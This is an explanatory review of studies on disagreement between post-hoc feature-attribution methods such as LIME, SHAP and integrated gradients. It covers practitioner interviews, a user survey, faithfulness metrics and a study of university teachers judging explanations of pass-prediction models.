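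$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{f}\left(1 - \frac{|R_a(f) - R_b(f)|}{k}\right)$$

The sum runs over the shared top features, and $R_a(f)$ and $R_b(f)$ are the two positions of feature $f$. In the example, prior crimes and age each score 2/3, so the measure is 0.44 instead of 0.

### Disagreement in tables of data

Krishna and colleagues then measured how much six methods disagree: LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. They used two main tabular datasets. One has seven features describing criminal defendants. The models had to predict whether COMPAS, a commercial program judges use to estimate the risk of reoffending, rated each defendant high or low risk. The other dataset, German Credit, has 20 features describing 1,000 loan applicants.

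They trained a logistic regression, a neural network and two models built from decision trees on each dataset. They explained predictions for 1,198 COMPAS cases and 200 credit cases, but didn't use gradient-based methods on the tree models, which have no useful gradients. They raised the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, so chance should affect the explanations less than it does in everyday use.

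On both datasets, most models and pairs of methods had several cases with a rank correlation near or below zero, where knowing one method's ranking would not help predict the other's. The stricter measures showed more disagreement than the lenient ones, but this follows from their definitions, since signed rank agreement can never exceed feature agreement.

Feature agreement on COMPAS should be interpreted carefully because the main comparison used the top five of only seven features. Any two sets of five out of seven share at least three, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6. Two random rankings of the seven features would average 0.71 on feature agreement and 0.14 on rank agreement. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) warns about this problem in studies of text, where too large a $k$ brings in unimportant words and artificially raises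 agreement.

The methods disagreed at least as much on German Credit as on COMPAS. Krishna and colleagues suggest that more features give the methods more ways to differ. For rank agreement, this is partly due to chance, because two random rankings put the same feature in a given position one time in seven with seven features and one time in 20 with 20. Rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement don't have this problem, since random rankings average 0 and 0.5 respectively, however many features there are. On further datasets with 54 and 128 features, they saw no drastic change in these two measures. But on the largest dataset, LIME and KernelSHAP had a much lower rank correlation with the other methods.

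The methods also disagreed at least as much about the neural network as about the logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the true explanation of a complex model is harder to find, so different methods may produce different false ones. This may be part of the reason, but it cannot explain why methods disagree about a logistic regression, which is one of the simplest models.

A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The gradient and SmoothGrad therefore rank features by weight, while gradient times input, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, rank them by weight times value. Suppose the weight is 2 for a felony charge, which is either 1 or 0, and 0.3 for each prior crime. For a defendant with a felony charge and ten prior crimes, the first two methods correctly rank the charge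 first (2 against 0.3), and the other two, also correctly, rank the prior crimes first (3 against 2).

The 2022 version of the paper describes the same split for every model to which the gradient-based methods apply. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the gradient disagreed strongly with both of the latter two methods. So at least some of the measured disagreement is between methods that output rates and methods that output amounts.

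In a more recent example from lending, Pratama and Tseng used SHAP and LIME to explain a model trained on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications, then averaged each feature's importance over many applicants. The model had 17 features, and the two methods shared eight of their top ten, compared with about six expected by chance. They agreed less on the order, with a Kendall's tau of 0.43, meaning that about 71% of feature pairs came in the same order in both lists. An interviewee who cares only about which features are at the top might call this agreement, but one who cares about their order would not.

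### Disagreement in text and images

For text, Krishna and colleagues trained a neural network to sort news items into four topics and explained 7,600 predictions, treating each word as a feature. The gradient-based methods agreed with one another much more than with LIME or KernelSHAP, especially when the comparison covered the top 11 words instead of the top three.

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, found a different pattern. They used DistilBERT, a small language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. LIME and a version of SHAP agreed most, while every pair that included integrated gradients or gradient times input was in the group that agreed least. So a practitioner cannot learn from one study which methods will agree on their own model.

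Kamp and colleagues also compared only the words whose scores peaked above those of neighbouring words, instead of taking the same number of words from every explanation. Integrated gradients and gradient times input then agreed more with the other methods, although the scores had not changed.

The clearest exception to the general disagreement was on images. Krishna and colleagues explained the predictions of ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, on 1,449 photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole segments of each picture, agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, feature agreement of 0.95 and signed rank agreement of 0.82. The gradient-based methods scored individual pixels, and their rankings showed little or no agreement.

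LIME and KernelSHAP would be expected to agree on images, because when both switch segments on and off, they differ mainly in how they weight the altered copies. But that is usually their main difference on text too, where they agreed much less. The number of features may partly explain this, since there are fewer ways for explanations to differ on a picture divided into a few segments than on a sentence of 40 words.

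Pixels are a less natural unit. When a classifier responds to a dog's ear, one method may highlight one pixel and another method the pixel next to it. Rank correlation treats the two pixels as unrelated features, even though a person might see the same ear highlighted in both pictures.

Zhou and colleagues found similarly low agreement on DNA. They applied five methods, including LIME and integrated gradients, to three models that predict whether certain proteins bind to a DNA sequence. The average rank correlation was below 0.4 for every pair of methods. They also compared the 20 positions that each method ranked as most important in a sequence. They reported an overlap of at most 0.494, which they interpret as agreement on fewer than half of the positions. But they calculated overlap by dividing the number of shared positions by the number of distinct positions in the two lists combined.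 An overlap of 0.494 therefore means that the lists share about 13 of their 20 positions, a feature agreement of 0.66, so their overlap figures can't be compared directly with feature agreement from other studies.

### Wanting "consistent insights" from different quantities

The interviewees knew that different methods produce different kinds of numbers. Krishna and colleagues quote one of them as summing up the practitioners' perspective. This data scientist still wanted the explanations to give "consistent insights", with the same most important features in the same order.

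This would be reasonable to want if the methods differed only in their units. Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures are different numbers, but they always put days in the same order. LIME and SHAP can rank features differently, because converting a rate into an amount multiplies each feature's rate by a different number. This changed the order for the defendant with ten prior crimes. Sarpong and Commey go further and say of the plain gradient and KernelSHAP that "it would be strange if they agreed", because they compute different quantities. This is a little too strong, since different quantities can still produce the same ranking, but practitioners shouldn't rely on that.

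Two explanations can give a feature opposite signs and both be correct. The interviewee saw bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another, and would trust the prediction only with the first. Suppose a model adds 0.3 to the risk score for each past bankruptcy, the applicant has none, and the average applicant has 0.2. The gradient for bankruptcies is +0.3, because a bankruptcy would raise the applicant's risk. The Shapley value relative to the average applicant is $0.3 \times (0 - 0.2) = -0.06$, because having no bankruptcies puts the applicant's risk below average. The interviewee didn't name the methods, so their case may have been different. But a data scientist who followed their rule and saw only the Shapley value would distrust a sensible model.

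These remarks suggest that the interviewees saw the methods as competing answers to the question of which features matter most. Someone who thought that the gradient and SHAP answered different questions would not be troubled by different top features, and would want to know which question the customer had asked. The interviewees who refused to compare raw scores came closer to this view, but they did not object to comparing the rankings derived from those scores.

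It is less clear why 22 of the 25 almost always run several methods. They may want to look at a prediction from several angles, and *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) notes that disagreement can be a useful source of diversity, although researchers usually treat it as a problem. The wish for consistent insights fits better with using one method to check another. That check only works if the two methods measure the same thing but can still give different answers. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline always rank the features of a logistic regression identically, so their agreement is not evidence that the model is sensible or that the user picked the right baseline.

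The evidence for this reading is fairly thin. Twenty-four people refused to compare scores, but the wish for consistent insights comes from a single quotation, which Krishna and colleagues present as typical. The interview may also have encouraged this view, because asking what counts as a disagreement between two explanations suggests that they compete. Krishna and colleagues list three questions, none of them about what participants wanted to learn from an explanation. Some participants may have had a clear question in mind whenever they ran SHAP but had no occasion to mention it.

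## A survey in which participants chose between disagreeing explanations

The interviews established what data scientists call a disagreement. To find out what they do when they face one, Krishna and colleagues also ran an online survey, in which people looked at pairs of explanations and picked the one they would rely on. It had 25 participants, the same number as the interviews, but most were from a different group. Thirteen were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, and 12 were data scientists or machine-learning engineers at three companies. Twenty had used explanation methods in their work, for example to debug models or explain them to clients. The other five never had, but the results include their choices too.

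### What the participants saw

The survey opened with a page describing the seven COMPAS features and the neural network trained to predict the program's ratings. Participants had to assume that the network had correctly predicted a high risk. The page also gave a one-line summary of each of the six methods, with a link to the paper behind it, and told participants that they did not need to know more than this.

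Those summaries were the main guide for anyone new to the methods. They described KernelSHAP as a combination of LIME and Shapley values, and integrated gradients as a modification of the gradient that satisfies two axioms. Both descriptions made the method sound like an improvement on another in the list. Neither mentioned a baseline, so participants could not learn from the page that these two methods compare the defendant with one and the plain gradient does not.

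Each participant then saw five pairs of explanations, from a set of 15 that covered every pairing of the six methods. Each pair explained the prediction for a different defendant, showing each of the seven features as a bar coloured by sign. Participants rated how far the two explanations agreed. Unless they answered "completely agree", they then said which explanation they would rely on, or chose "it depends", and gave their reason. There was no time limit.

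Each of the 25 participants judged five pairs of explanations, giving 125 responses, or about eight per pair. Participants thought that the explanations completely agreed in 4% of responses, mostly agreed in 28%, mostly disagreed in 50% and completely disagreed in 18%. Everyone who saw the gradient beside SmoothGrad found some agreement, and everyone who saw it beside integrated gradients found some disagreement. This matches the split between rates and amounts that Krishna and colleagues had measured on the same data.

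The two kinds of disagreement add up to 68%, but this doesn't estimate how often methods disagree, because the researchers selected the cases. In the main text, they write that they picked the pairs to show various levels of agreement, but in the appendix, they write that for each pair of methods they took the defendant whose two explanations had the highest rank correlation.

Both descriptions could be true, since the highest correlation may be close to 1 for some pairs of methods and much lower for others. If so, participants saw each pair where it agreed most, and a typical defendant would have produced more disagreement than 68%. It would be a little odd for participants to find so much disagreement in these cases, though they may have compared the signs and lengths of the bars as well as their order. The appendix may also say "maximized" by mistake for "minimized", in which case 68%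 would be too high for a typical defendant.

The selection also affects the choices. If the two explanations were nearly the same, it mattered little which one a participant picked. Participants who answered "mostly agree" still had to choose, and they gave about 35 of the roughly 120 responses to the second question, which was about resolving disagreement.

### Which explanations they relied on

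Participants answered "it depends" in 38% of cases. When they did choose, they clearly favoured KernelSHAP, choosing it 66.7% of the time and gradient times input only 7.0% of the time. These percentages would fit 28 choices out of 42 for KernelSHAP and 3 out of 43 for gradient times input. Totals of 42 and 43 are about the number of responses one would expect for the five pairs that include each method.

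Participants who chose between the same two methods often made the same choice. For the gradient and SmoothGrad, for example, every participant picked either SmoothGrad or neither. But for most pairs there was no consensus, because so many participants declined to choose.

Krishna and colleagues sorted participants' reasons into three themes. In 33% of cases, participants thought one method was inherently better because of its theory, its stability or the date of its paper, and did not refer to the explanation they were shown. In 32%, they said one explanation matched their intuition better. In 23%, they said that LIME and SHAP are better for tabular data, often as their only reason.

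The reasons differed between the four most popular methods:

| Method chosen | Main reasons |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | better for tabular data (36%), more familiar (25%), a better method overall (14%) |
| LIME | better for tabular data (54%), more familiar or easier to interpret (15%) |
| SmoothGrad | something about the explanation shown (58%), a newer or better paper (33%) |
| Integrated gradients | a better paper (86%) |

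The three main themes don't include familiarity, although participants cited it for a quarter of their KernelSHAP choices. Familiarity may account for the 12% of choices that the themes don't cover. If participants chose KernelSHAP 28 times and LIME 13 times, they cited tabular data 17 times, which matches the reported 23% of roughly 74 choices. They would then have cited familiarity nine times, which is 12%.

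Many of the reasons that refer to tabular data are also about habit. "I use LIME for structured data" describes what the participant usually does, and "SHAP is more commonly used" describes what others do. Neither is a claim that the method is more accurate on tabular data. If these answers count as choosing by familiarity, familiarity, theory and intuition each explain about a third of the choices.

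These are all percentages of choices, not of people. A participant who believes SHAP is the right tool for tables could give that reason up to five times, so as few as four people could have made the 17 choices based on tabular data.

The rule about tables favours one method over the other in only eight of the 15 pairs. It doesn't separate LIME from KernelSHAP, or one gradient-based method from another. If the choices were spread evenly over the pairs, participants used the rule in about two in five of the cases where it favoured one method.

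### Differences between industry and academia

The 2024 version of the paper breaks the results down by workplace. Readers can use this breakdown to check the totals, since the two workplace groups were almost the same size and each total should be close to the midpoint between the two groups' results.

| Reason | Academia | Industry | Midpoint | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory or date of the paper | 25% | 42% | 33.5% | 33% |
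| Match with intuition | 40% | 26% | 33% | 32% |
| LIME and SHAP suit tabular data | 7.5% | 26% | 17% | 23% |

The first two rows fit, but the third doesn't. A figure of 23% would require industry participants to have made about five of every six choices, which the other two rows rule out. Krishna and colleagues may have sorted some answers differently the second time. The breakdown lists one academic participant's remark that SmoothGrad "seems to mainly apply to image processing and not tabular tasks" as an example of a reason about theory, although the remark is about the type of data.

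Other answers were equally hard to sort. One participant preferred SmoothGrad because of the gradient's "unstability problems", which counts as a reason based on the explanation shown, while another participant's similar answer, that "gradient explanations are more unstable", counts as theory. The boundaries between the themes are so loose that differences of a few percentage points aren't meaningful.

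Industry participants chose SHAP in 80% of cases and academics in 60%. With only about 20 responses from each group, this gap could easily be due to chance. Each pair of methods had only about four responses per group. Between LIME and integrated gradients, half of the industry participants (perhaps two people) chose LIME, while the academics preferred neither. Between SHAP and the gradient, all of the industry participants (perhaps four people) chose SHAP, and the academics were divided between SHAP and neither.

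### The answers "it depends"

Participants declined to choose in about 46 responses (38%). Krishna and colleagues list six reasons for this and quote a response for each, but do not report how often each occurred.

Some participants wanted more information, such as the feature values. These are useful because someone can use them to turn the gradient into gradient times input and see that the two don't conflict.

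Others wanted to ask a domain expert. An expert on criminal justice may know what predicts reoffending, but not what this network computed. One participant would have combined the two explanations, and noted that "age might be doing weird things" while length of stay and race lowered the prediction in both. Others rejected both explanations, in one case because neither matched the participant's intuition. Some did not know which to trust.

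Only the sixth rationale follows the advice to choose a method based on the question being asked. This participant pointed out that the two methods "have different interpretations" and said the choice would depend on whether they were more interested in "comparing my explanation to some baseline individual state" or in "understanding the immediate local behavior".

In the loan example, one explanation would show where the applicant's 1.5 points came from, and the other would show what another year in the job would add. The participant saw that two explanations can differ in this way without either being wrong.

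This answer shows one of the three signs of following the advice, because the reason refers to what the participant wants to learn. It nearly shows a second, because the participant expected their choice to change with the question. But they only predicted this change, which is easier than making it. They also could not act on the distinction in the survey, because the information page did not state which baselines the researchers had used.

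Two other answers come close. In one, from the closing questionnaire, a participant preferred LIME because the alternatives don't necessarily capture "what I actually want to know about the local behavior". The other was given as a reason for choosing between two explanations: "I have no reason to believe the gradient holds anywhere other than very locally". Krishna and colleagues classify this as a reason about theory, but it also shows that the participant cared about more than very small changes. All three answers may come from the same person, so the number of participants who thought this way is unknown.

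### What the participants do at work

After the five pairs, Krishna and colleagues asked the 20 people with experience of explanation methods about their own work. One declined to answer because they weren't a practitioner. Of the other 19, 16 explained models of tabular data, 11 of images and six of text. Fourteen used LIME, 14 used SHAP and 13 used a gradient method. Nine said they preferred LIME and SHAP, and three preferred LIME alone. They mentioned that these methods work on any model, are easy to understand and have standard implementations.

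Fourteen of the 19 (74%) said that they come across disagreement between explanations in their daily work. Three of the five who said no had not really paid attention to the issue. When asked how they resolve the disagreements, the 14 gave three kinds of answer:

| How they resolve disagreement | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Personal heuristics, such as a favourite method or the best-documented package | 50% | 7 |
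| No method, or unsure | 36% | 5 |
| Metrics of how accurately an explanation describes the model | 14% | 2 |

Krishna and colleagues add up the first two rows and report in their conclusion that 86% of "online user study responses" showed practitioners using arbitrary heuristics or not knowing what to do. That 86% is 12 of 14 people, though a reader could easily take it as a share of the 25 participants or of the 125 responses to the pairs. The 12 are 63% of the 19 people who answered the questionnaire and 48% of everyone in the survey. Even if the 14 had been a random sample of practitioners who notice disagreement, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 96%.

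The 86% also combines five people who had no method, some of whom asked researchers for guidance, with seven who used heuristics. One of the seven described "data scientists picking their favorite algorithm", which sounds arbitrary. But another relied on rules of thumb based on results in research papers, and it seems harsh to call that arbitrary too.

Of the two people in the last row, one described a quantitative assessment of properties such as faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. The other wrote only that they "might try" a metric. So perhaps one of the 14 regularly measures which explanation is more accurate.

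### Metrics can disagree too

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that three standard measures of faithfulness can disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful, so someone who compares explanations by faithfulness still has to choose a measure.

One of the three is infidelity. It subtracts a random change $I$ from the input and checks how well the scores $\phi$ predict the effect on the output $s$:

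$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\big)^2\Big]$$

A lower value is better. Another metric, comprehensiveness, measures how far the output falls after removing the features that an explanation ranks highest. A larger fall is better.

The loan model from earlier, $\min(x_1, 1) + 0.5\,x_2$, shows that infidelity and comprehensiveness can favor different explanations. For the applicant with three years in the job and $10,000 saved, the gradient is (0, 0.5), and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give (1, 0.5). Reducing the time in the job by a tenth of a year leaves the output unchanged, as the gradient predicts, while the scores from integrated gradients predict a fall of 0.1. The gradient therefore has the better infidelity for small changes. Comprehensiveness is tested by setting each explanation's top feature to zero, which is savings for the gradient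 and time in the job for integrated gradients. Removing savings lowers the output by 0.5 and removing time in the job lowers it by 1, so integrated gradients have the better comprehensiveness.

As with the benchmarks of Han and colleagues, choosing a metric means choosing which question to answer. Infidelity with small changes tests what the applicant could change now, and comprehensiveness tests where the existing points came from. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the setting must justify the choice, for example through the purpose of the notices in which US lenders must state their principal reasons for refusing a loan. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, which compares such metrics on tabular data, likewise warns that having so many metrics still leaves users unsure how to proceed.

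### Participants had no question to choose by

The survey is weak evidence that people ignore what they want to find out when they choose a method, because Krishna and colleagues asked participants which explanation they would rely on without saying what for. A defence lawyer, an auditor and the network's developer would want to know different things about the same defendant, and the participants did not know which of these roles to take.

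Participants saw both explanations from the start, and the question never changed. The only possible sign that they chose according to the question is therefore the reason they gave afterwards, which is the weakest of the three signs.

Participants chose a method in 62% of cases, although they could have answered "it depends." This is some evidence that they don't really follow the advice, since someone who did would have noticed that the purpose was missing and answered "it depends" every time. But people who take a survey usually try to give the answer they think is expected, and showing them two explanations and asking which one to rely on suggests that one is better.

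The answers about daily work are more informative because they concern the participants' own purposes, which they had just listed: understanding models, debugging them, explaining them to clients and doing research. None of the three groups of answers about resolving disagreement involves matching the method to the purpose, and nobody in the published quotations reports using one method for debugging and another for clients. However, the evidence is only a few short written answers from 14 people, and someone might match methods to purposes without thinking of this as resolving a disagreement.

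### A case for the heuristics, and its limits

Some of the participants' heuristics are reasonable, at least as starting points, although in their conclusion Krishna and colleagues call the heuristics arbitrary.

Theory is often a good reason to prefer a method, but only for people who want what the theory guarantees. For example, someone who wants scores that add up to the difference between two predictions should prefer integrated gradients to SmoothGrad, because only integrated gradients guarantees this. The participant who found integrated gradients "more rigorous" because of the paper and its axioms did not mention wanting what the axioms provide. The information page may have suggested this reason to participants, since it mentioned axioms only for integrated gradients.

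Publication date is a much worse guide. The papers that introduced SHAP and integrated gradients both appeared in 2017, a year after the LIME paper. A newer paper usually reports improvements over an older method, but on tests that its authors chose.

The rule that LIME and SHAP are for tabular data arose because many models of tabular data consist of decision trees, where gradient methods don't work. However, the model in the survey was a neural network, and all six methods work on it, so the participants were applying the rule to a model that didn't need it.

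LIME and SHAP could still be more accurate on tabular data. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) tested this with neural networks trained on artificial tables of 20 features. Known formulas generated the data, so Katakam could calculate each feature's true importance in each case. The table gives the average rank correlation between these true scores and each method's scores.

| Formula behind the data | SHAP | LIME | Integrated gradients | Gradient times input |
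|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Nonlinear, few relevant features | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Interacting features | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

This supports half of the rule. SHAP beat both gradient-based methods on all three tasks, while LIME came first on the linear task and last on the other two. The test used a version of SHAP designed for neural networks, not KernelSHAP, so the result does not apply directly to the method that participants liked so much. Katakam was also proposing a new method, which had the highest rank correlation on every task.

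Using this test to choose an explanation has a further problem. The true scores come from the formula that generated the data, while an explanation is supposed to describe the network. If the network has learned the formula imperfectly, a method that describes the network accurately will lose marks. Katakam tried to limit this by leaving out cases that the network got wrong, but a network can reach the right answer with the wrong slopes.

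Katakam also tested the methods on two real datasets, one about incomes and one about credit card defaults. The test replaced the features that each method ranked highest overall with their averages, retrained the network and measured how much accuracy the network lost. All the methods performed almost equally well. Using SHAP out of habit therefore seems to do little harm when the goal is to find which columns of a table are generally important, but the test doesn't show that it is harmless for explaining a single decision.

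Familiarity can also be a good reason to choose a method. People who know a tool well are less likely to use too few samples or forget to rescale the baseline, and a well-documented package makes such mistakes easier to find. It therefore makes sense to use the method you know, provided both methods answer the same question. SHAP, for example, makes a comparison with a baseline, so knowing it well isn't a reason to use it when you want a description of local behaviour.

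Intuition is the hardest of the heuristics to defend. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws on Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. Some methods produce the same explanation even after someone replaces the model's weights with random numbers, so that explanation reveals nothing about the model, however sensible it looks.

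Intuition was slightly more useful in the survey than it usually is, because participants had to assume that the prediction was correct. A model that is right may well have sensible reasons, though it may also have bad ones, like the newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting". An explanation that looks absurd can be a reason to check for a bug, but checking is different from switching to the other explanation. One participant who chose KernelSHAP because it fitted their hunch admitted that the hunch was "not necessary true".

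Some of the intuitions were about the wrong task. An industry participant preferred the gradient because it gave positive scores to "features that seem intuitively relevant for predicting recidivism", including whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. But the network was predicting COMPAS's rating, not recidivism, and that rating could not have been based on whether the defendant later reoffended. The information page made this mistake more likely by describing the rating as corresponding to whether the defendant would commit another crime.

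Another participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this might be "a sign of a biased underlying data distribution". Krishna and colleagues list the remark among the examples of choosing by intuition. If the network did rate this defendant by age and race, gradient times input was the explanation to keep, and someone who rejected it for looking wrong would have missed evidence of bias. But the pattern could also arise because gradient times input gives a score of zero to any feature whose value is zero, so a defendant with no prior crimes may get no score for prior crimes whatever the network does with them. One could test whether the network used race by changing the defendant's race in the data and running the network again, but the survey participants could not do this.

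## University teachers asked which of several explanations they trust

In the survey, participants could see which method had produced each explanation, so the method's reputation may also have influenced them in the 32% of cases where they said they chose by intuition. In *Trusting the Explainers*, Swamy, Du and colleagues (2023) showed university teachers three unlabelled explanations of the same model and asked which one they agreed with most. The favourite varied by course, and 12 of the 42 choices went to an explanation that the researchers had deliberately falsified.

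### Models that predict who will pass

Swamy and colleagues trained a neural network for each of nine courses from EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, to predict whether a student would pass. Seven were massive open online courses (MOOCs), which anyone can join, and two were flipped classrooms, where enrolled students watch lectures online before coming to class. Each network used 110 features per week of the course, such as the time a student spent on videos and the number of different quiz problems attempted, all computed from the student's clicks.

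The researchers arranged the courses in five pairs, each chosen for one difference that matters in teaching. Two pairs match a flipped classroom with a MOOC on the same subject. The other three pairs differ in the number of quizzes per video, the pass rate, and the language (English or French). The researchers assumed that such a difference would affect how students behave and so appear in the explanations. But the pairs are only loosely controlled. The two courses chosen for their difference in quizzes also differ in subject and pass rate, since 71% of students passed the numerical analysis course and 45% passed the geomatics course.

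Swamy and colleagues compared LIME with KernelSHAP by explaining predictions for 100 students per course, half of whom had passed. They measured how much the methods' top ten features overlapped and how closely their rankings of all the features correlated. Neither measure showed strong agreement between the two methods on any course, and the choice of method affected the scores more than the course did. *Evaluating the Explainers* (2022), an earlier paper from the same group, had reached the same conclusion with five methods and five MOOCs.

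Part of this gap comes from a default setting in LIME's software, which keeps at most ten features per explanation, while SHAP spreads small scores over many. Most features therefore tie at zero in LIME's ranking for any one student, which can lower the rank correlation even where the methods agree about the top features. But the setting doesn't explain why the signs differed. In both courses of the quiz pair, SHAP gave an important negative score to the number of different problems attempted, while LIME gave it a neutral or positive score.

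### What happened in the interviews

Swamy and colleagues interviewed 26 teachers for 30 to 45 minutes each. They used the first five interviews to improve the charts and questions, so the results come from the other 21. All 21 taught science, engineering, data science or computer science at university level. Sixteen were professors or lecturers, and 12 had taught a MOOC. The researchers found them largely through their own networks. Some may have known a good deal about machine learning, but they took part as experts on courses and students, not as data scientists who build models or choose explanation methods.

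Each teacher judged one pair of courses. Ten got the programming pair, a flipped classroom and a MOOC, and 11 got the quiz pair. The interviewer asked them to imagine that they taught the first course and a colleague taught the second. In the programming scenario, the interviewer said that the networks predicted passing and failing with at least 90% balanced accuracy and that three state-of-the-art methods had explained them.

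Before seeing any explanation, the teachers picked the two features that they thought best indicated passing each course and the two that best indicated failing it. They chose from 11 features for the programming pair and 8 for the quiz pair, and could use the same feature for both outcomes. The researchers had built these lists from the features with the highest or lowest scores in the three explanations, so every option was already important according to at least one explanation.

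The interviewer then showed three bar charts labelled M1, M2 and M3. A long green or red bar meant the feature was important, according to the method, for telling passing students from failing ones. The teachers said which explanation they agreed with most and why, and rated how closely the three agreed. They then did the same for the second course, where the labels no longer matched the same methods.

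The teachers judged charts of averages over many students, while the survey participants judged explanations of single predictions. Averaging can hide a feature's effect on individual students. If attempting many problems raises the prediction for one student and attempting few lowers it for another, the two scores may cancel out in the average.

The colours were also hard to interpret. According to Swamy and colleagues, the explanations could show that time spent on videos mattered for passing students, but not whether more time helped or hurt, and teachers found this distinction hard to grasp. A teacher who believes that watching more videos helps students pass could not be sure which colour would confirm it.

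### The falsified explanation

One of the three charts was a control, which the researchers call a confounder. They made it by starting with the contrastive explanation method, which identifies the features that must be present or absent for a model to keep its prediction, and deliberately introducing errors by switching features from indicators of passing to indicators of failing. They didn't tell the teachers about the errors. Without this control, a preference for LIME or SHAP might only mean that it was the better of two poor options.

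The confounder was therefore a real explanation with false signs. Swamy and colleagues don't report how many signs they switched, but they describe no change to which features had large scores. A teacher who looked mainly at the length of the bars could have had a good reason to choose it. They would have struggled to spot the error because the colours were hard to interpret. A chart of random scores would have been a stricter test.

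### Preferences by course

The table converts the published percentages into numbers of teachers.

| Course | Teachers | SHAP | LIME | Confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, flipped classroom | 10 | 8 (80%) | 1 (10%) | 1 (10%) |
| Programming, MOOC | 10 | 3 (30%) | 3 (30%) | 4 (40%) |
| Numerical analysis, MOOC | 11 | 6 (54.5%) | 0 | 5 (45.5%) |
| Geomatics, MOOC | 11 | 0 | 9 (81.8%) | 2 (18.2%) |
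| All choices | 42 | 17 (40%) | 13 (31%) | 12 (29%) |

For geomatics, the paper gives the confounder 19.2%, which would bring the total to 101%. Two of 11 teachers is 18.2%.

Across all four courses, each explanation was chosen close to the 14 times expected from random picking, and the confounder was chosen almost as often as LIME. Within single courses, though, the choices were far from random. If ten people pick among three charts by chance, at least eight choose the same one about 1% of the time, and at least nine of 11 do so about 0.4% of the time. In two of the four courses the teachers mostly agreed, on SHAP in one and on LIME in the other, although Swamy and colleagues conclude that experts do not agree on which explanations are most trustworthy.

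Familiarity with a method is unlikely to explain these choices, because the charts didn't label the methods. A teacher could have recognised LIME by its few long bars, or liked charts of that kind, but would then probably have chosen LIME for both courses. Only three of the 21 teachers chose the same method twice, and about four would have done so by chance if each teacher's two choices were unrelated.

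One of the three repeat choices was for the confounder, the falsified explanation. In the quiz pair, one teacher trusted the same method in both courses, and it must have been the confounder because nobody chose LIME for numerical analysis or SHAP for geomatics.

### Did the teachers choose what they expected?

Swamy and colleagues suggest that the teachers may have picked whichever explanation best confirmed their existing beliefs about each course, or that they may have been unsure whether the methods agreed. A few paragraphs later, in their summary, they state as fact that the teachers' beliefs led them to trust explanations that matched, but the data don't support this stronger claim.

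The best evidence comes from comparing teachers' predictions with the explanations they later chose. Of the features they had picked, 46.8% were among the top three in their chosen explanation. If this means the top three of the features on the list, random picks would match about 33% of the time overall (27% for the programming pair and 37.5% for the quiz pair), so the teachers' predictions matched more often than chance. Much of the excess comes from numerical analysis, where 68.2% matched. In the other three courses, about 39% matched, against 31% by chance.

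A match between teachers' predictions and the explanation they chose doesn't show that the match caused the choice. If most teachers picked time spent on videos, and all three charts gave it a long bar, their predictions would match the two rejected charts as well as the chosen one. Testing for this would require comparing the match for the chosen and rejected charts, but Swamy and colleagues report only the match with the chosen one.

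When they also compared the direction, meaning whether the feature indicated passing or failing, the match fell to 26.5%:

| Course | Picks that matched in direction |
|---|---|
| Numerical analysis, MOOC | 38.6% |
| Geomatics, MOOC | 25% |
| Programming, flipped classroom | 21% |
| Programming, MOOC | 20% |

Swamy and colleagues note that none of these figures reaches 50% and infer that the teachers were not very accurate about direction. But they don't spell out what counted as a match, and the meaning of the figures depends on it. If a bar only had to have the right colour, guessing would succeed about half the time, and 26.5% would mean that teachers mostly chose explanations that contradicted their predictions. If the feature also had to be in the top three, guessing would succeed about 16% of the time, and 26.5% would be some evidence that teachers chose explanations that fit their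 expectations.

Teachers' predictions were not unusually close to their chosen explanation in the two courses with a clear favourite. Eight of ten teachers chose SHAP for the flipped programming course, but their predictions matched it in direction only 21% of the time. If they had chosen SHAP because it fitted a shared belief, the match would probably have been closer, unless the other two charts fitted even worse.

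Teachers picked one feature, the number of different problems attempted, seven times as a sign of passing geomatics. SHAP gave this feature a negative score and LIME gave it a neutral or positive one. The teachers then chose LIME nine times and never chose SHAP, which is consistent with choosing the explanation that matched their expectations. But SHAP also gave the feature a negative score for numerical analysis, where six of 11 teachers chose SHAP and none chose LIME.

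The example is also unreliable because the paper contradicts itself about the two courses. In its data, numerical analysis has 9.14 quizzes per video and geomatics has 3.89. But in the scenario it describes, the interviewer told teachers that numerical analysis had many videos and few quizzes, and that the other course had many more quizzes than videos. The results section describes geomatics as the course with high active learning in one place and low active learning in another. If the seven picks belong to numerical analysis, the example is evidence against choosing by expectation. And if the interviewers used that description, the teachers based their expectations of numerical analysis on false information.

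Swamy and colleagues report the answers as trust, but the interviewer asked which explanation the teachers *agreed with* most. That wording encouraged teachers to compare each chart with what they already believed, especially as they had just written down their predictions. The interviewer also asked why, but the paper doesn't break down the reasons, which might have shown whether teachers cared about particular features, the look of the chart or something else.

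The most plausible single reason for the teachers' choices is still that they preferred charts that matched their expectations, because they knew little about the charts beyond how they looked and whether they made sense. Researchers could test this by showing each teacher two charts with the same number and length of bars, one that fits the teacher's predictions and one that contradicts them. If teachers reliably chose the chart that fit their predictions, layout could not be the reason.

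### No decision to make

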